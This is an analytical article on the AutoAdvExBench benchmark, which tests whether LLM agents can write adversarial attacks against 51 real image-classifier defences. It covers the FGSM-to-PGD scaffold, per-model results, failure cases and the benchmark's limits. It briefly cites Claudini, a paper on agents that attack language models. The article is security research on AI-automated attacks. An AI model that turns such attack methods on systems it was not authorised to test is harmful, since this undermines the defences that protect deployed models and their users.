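The halfway threshold makes a score of 100% impossible. Mądry's 2017 paper is one of the 46, and RobustBench lists his CIFAR-10 network at 87.14% on unaltered images and 44.04% under AutoAttack. Half of 87.14% is 43.57%, so AutoAttack would not count as breaking it. Several other entries also use adversarial training, including TRADES and MART, which kept 57.2% and 61.6% accuracy against the best agent. These networks may be robust. The real defences that survived therefore include both some that work and some that the agents failed to attack properly.

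### Four steps

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1 wrote no working attacks when given only the code and paper for each defence, even with eight attempts. When the models could see the errors and revise their code up to 30 times, they broke between one and three defences each.

Carlini and colleagues then split the work into the steps a human attacker would take:

1. Write a function that takes an image and returns the defence's class probabilities.
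2. Make that function differentiable.
3. Run FGSM, to check that the gradient points in a useful direction.
4. Extend it to a multi-step attack such as PGD, and return the resulting images.

The team therefore chose most of the attack in advance, using a single-step attack as a test and a multi-step attack to produce the result. The agent has the most freedom in the second step of the task, where it may have to invent a differentiable approximation of a part of the defence that has no gradient, as in BPDA.

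The table shows how many of the 51 real implementations each model got through each step.

| Step | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running the defence | 12 | 18 | 14 | 15 | 31 |
| Making it differentiable | 9 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| FGSM | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| PGD | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| Average accuracy left | 72.7% | 76.6% | 78.5% | 67.2% | 63.5% |

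If an attack returned the images unchanged, average accuracy would be 85.8%. The first three rows involve some judgement, because nobody can say exactly when a function becomes "usefully" differentiable.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 40 defences, and on half of those it never got past the first step. Many defences process the image with ordinary Python code that is hard to rewrite in a form the attack can use. With some randomised defences, the model had a correct function but discarded it because its outputs did not exactly match the original's. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, an early version of Google's machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that this version does not have. Without those 16, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate would be 31%.

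### Results in March and July 2025

*AutoAdvExBench* appeared as a preprint in March 2025. The conference version (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) followed in July with a newer model, Claude Opus 4, and an ensemble of agents. The third row of the table counts every defence that at least one agent in the preprint broke.

| Agent | Version | Simplified defences | Real defences |
|---|---|---|---|
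| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Both | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Preprint | 54% | 21% |
| All agents in the preprint, combined | Preprint | 83% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Conference | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble | Conference | 87% | 37% |

(The 13% is slightly off. The detailed results show that Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke six of 51, or 12%, while a figure caption in the preprint says nine.)

On the fairest comparisons, the success rate on real defences rose between the two versions from 27% for the earlier agents combined to 37% for the ensemble, and from 21% for the preprint's best single agent to 30% for Claude Opus 4.

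Claude 3.5 Sonnet could attack most of the simplified defences, so it evidently knew the standard techniques. Its low score on real defences suggests that it had difficulty working with research code. It is less clear why Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on the real defences but worse on the simplified ones. Chance may have played a part, since there are only 24 simplified defences. On one of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet left accuracy unchanged at 92.3%, while the same model with extended reasoning reduced it to zero.

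Reasoning models generally did worse in this set-up, as did Claude 3.5 Sonnet when o3-mini advised it after every five actions. Against k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA), Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced accuracy from 85.0% to 2.0% on its own, but only to 58.4% with o3-mini's advice. Carlini and colleagues think reasoning models need a differently designed agent.

The attacks were cheap, at $0.51 per defence for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $3.74 for o1.

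### One break and one failure

MagNet, which cleans images with an autoencoder, was among the easiest real defences to break. An autoencoder is a neural network, so an agent that gets the code running can compute a gradient through it without a stand-in and use that gradient in PGD. Five of the six agents with published results reduced accuracy from 71.1% to 0.4% or less.

"Ensemble everything everywhere" was much harder to attack. Only one agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, has a recorded result against it, and it reduced accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.7%. Human attackers had reduced accuracy to 54.0% with ordinary PGD, before they adapted the attack to the defence. The agent's attack was therefore weaker than a competent standard attack, and too weak for the defence's particular design to matter.

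Other failures came from bad stand-ins for missing gradients. In one case, the model put everything that had no gradient into a single block and wrote a gradient for it based on the sum of the input pixels. A sum rises equally with every pixel, so FGSM could presumably do little more than brighten or darken the whole image. The code ran and produced a nonzero gradient, but the gradient gave the attack no useful direction. Against a purifier by Mao and colleagues, the attack slightly raised accuracy, from 88.9% to 89.5%.

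The next table compares the best result from any agent in the preprint with the attacks by people and standard pipelines described earlier. The versions and budgets sometimes differ, so only large gaps in the results matter. "None" means no agent has a recorded result.

| Defence | No attack | Best agent | Earlier attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | 71.1% | 0.1% | 0% to 1% |
| k-WTA | 85.0% | 2.0% | 0% to 0.16% |
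| Error-correcting codes | 89.0% | 62.9% | under 5% |
| Ensemble everything everywhere | 85.2% | 83.7% | 10.9% |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | 94.0% | None | 0.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 52.6% | None | 0.1% |
| DiffPure | 91.1% | None | 42.5% to 48.1% |

Adversarial logit pairing is a striking omission, because Engstrom and colleagues had broken it mainly by running PGD for more steps. The obstacle for the agents was probably the software. DiffPure is a harder technical problem because attacking it takes a lot of graphics memory. The agents had 16 gigabytes, and Lee and Kim could fit only 20 of DiffPure's denoising steps into 40 gigabytes. An agent would have had to think of checkpointing or a shorter surrogate process to reduce the memory needed.

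### How far to trust the scores

Some of the 75 defences had published breaks, which the models may have seen in training. Carlini and colleagues doubted that this mattered much, because success rates were low and did not improve significantly when they gave the model the paper describing the attack. This argument was reasonable in March 2025, but it depends on the models being too weak to use the information. A stronger model could follow a published attack closely, and a high score would then show that it can reproduce research rather than break a new defence. The team suggests adding new defences as they appear.

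An attack that breaks a benchmark entry also does not always break the original defence. Carlini and colleagues warn that they may have used poor settings or simplified versions. Their MagNet entry classified only 71.1% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 86.8% for the original on CIFAR-10. Their DISCO entry classified only 8.9% of unaltered images correctly, so it barely worked even without an attack.

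More seriously, the preprint gives no simple baseline, such as how many of the 51 defences Square Attack or AutoAttack would break without an agent. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that gradient-free attacks can break many defences. Square Attack needs only a function that returns the defence's scores, and the benchmark can supply a working one. Square Attack would probably break at least one defence that no agent broke, the Max-Mahalanobis loss. In Croce and Hein's tests, it alone reduced the accuracy of a network with that loss to 35.8%, which would count as a break in this benchmark.

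All the models in both versions are long out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to what an agent could do today. No one appears to have published an AutoAdvExBench score for a model released in 2026. *Claudini* (2026), a paper on agents that design attacks on language models, still cites 21% and 75% as the best results.

### Can adaptive attacks be automated?

According to the 2020 statement, every defence needs an attack tuned to it, and this tuning cannot be automated. An agent that reads a defence's code and writes an attack for it is consistent with the first claim but challenges the second. This kind of automation differs from AutoAttack, which runs the same four attacks on every defence.

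Six of the thirteen defences from 2020 are in the benchmark, so the comparison with human attackers is fairly direct. Tramèr's team circumvented all six, and the agents in the preprint broke two, k-WTA and mixup inference. Mixup inference blends each image with others before classifying it. The agents may have had an advantage, because the 2020 paper explains how to attack both defences.

Even these two breaks are weak evidence that the agents can adapt. Every attack followed the same route from FGSM to PGD. Carlini and colleagues report that the model never found the right fix when a defence's obfuscated gradients led PGD in the wrong direction. Finding such fixes was most of the work in the human attacks on thermometer encoding, k-WTA and DiffPure. The agents of 2025 mainly automated the programming needed before a standard attack can run. That is useful to someone testing a new defence,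 especially at a few dollars or less per attempt, but a failed attempt is almost no evidence that the defence is robust.

There is still good reason to doubt that the statement will hold. Tramèr and colleagues needed only well-known techniques for their thirteen attacks. The hard part was choosing the right objective and seeing why an attempt had failed. Newer agents are good at recombining known methods and testing the results, at least in attacks on language models, where the agents in *Claudini* outperformed more than 30 existing methods mostly in this way. The same approach should suit image defences, since a program can score every attempt, but nobody seems to have published such a test.
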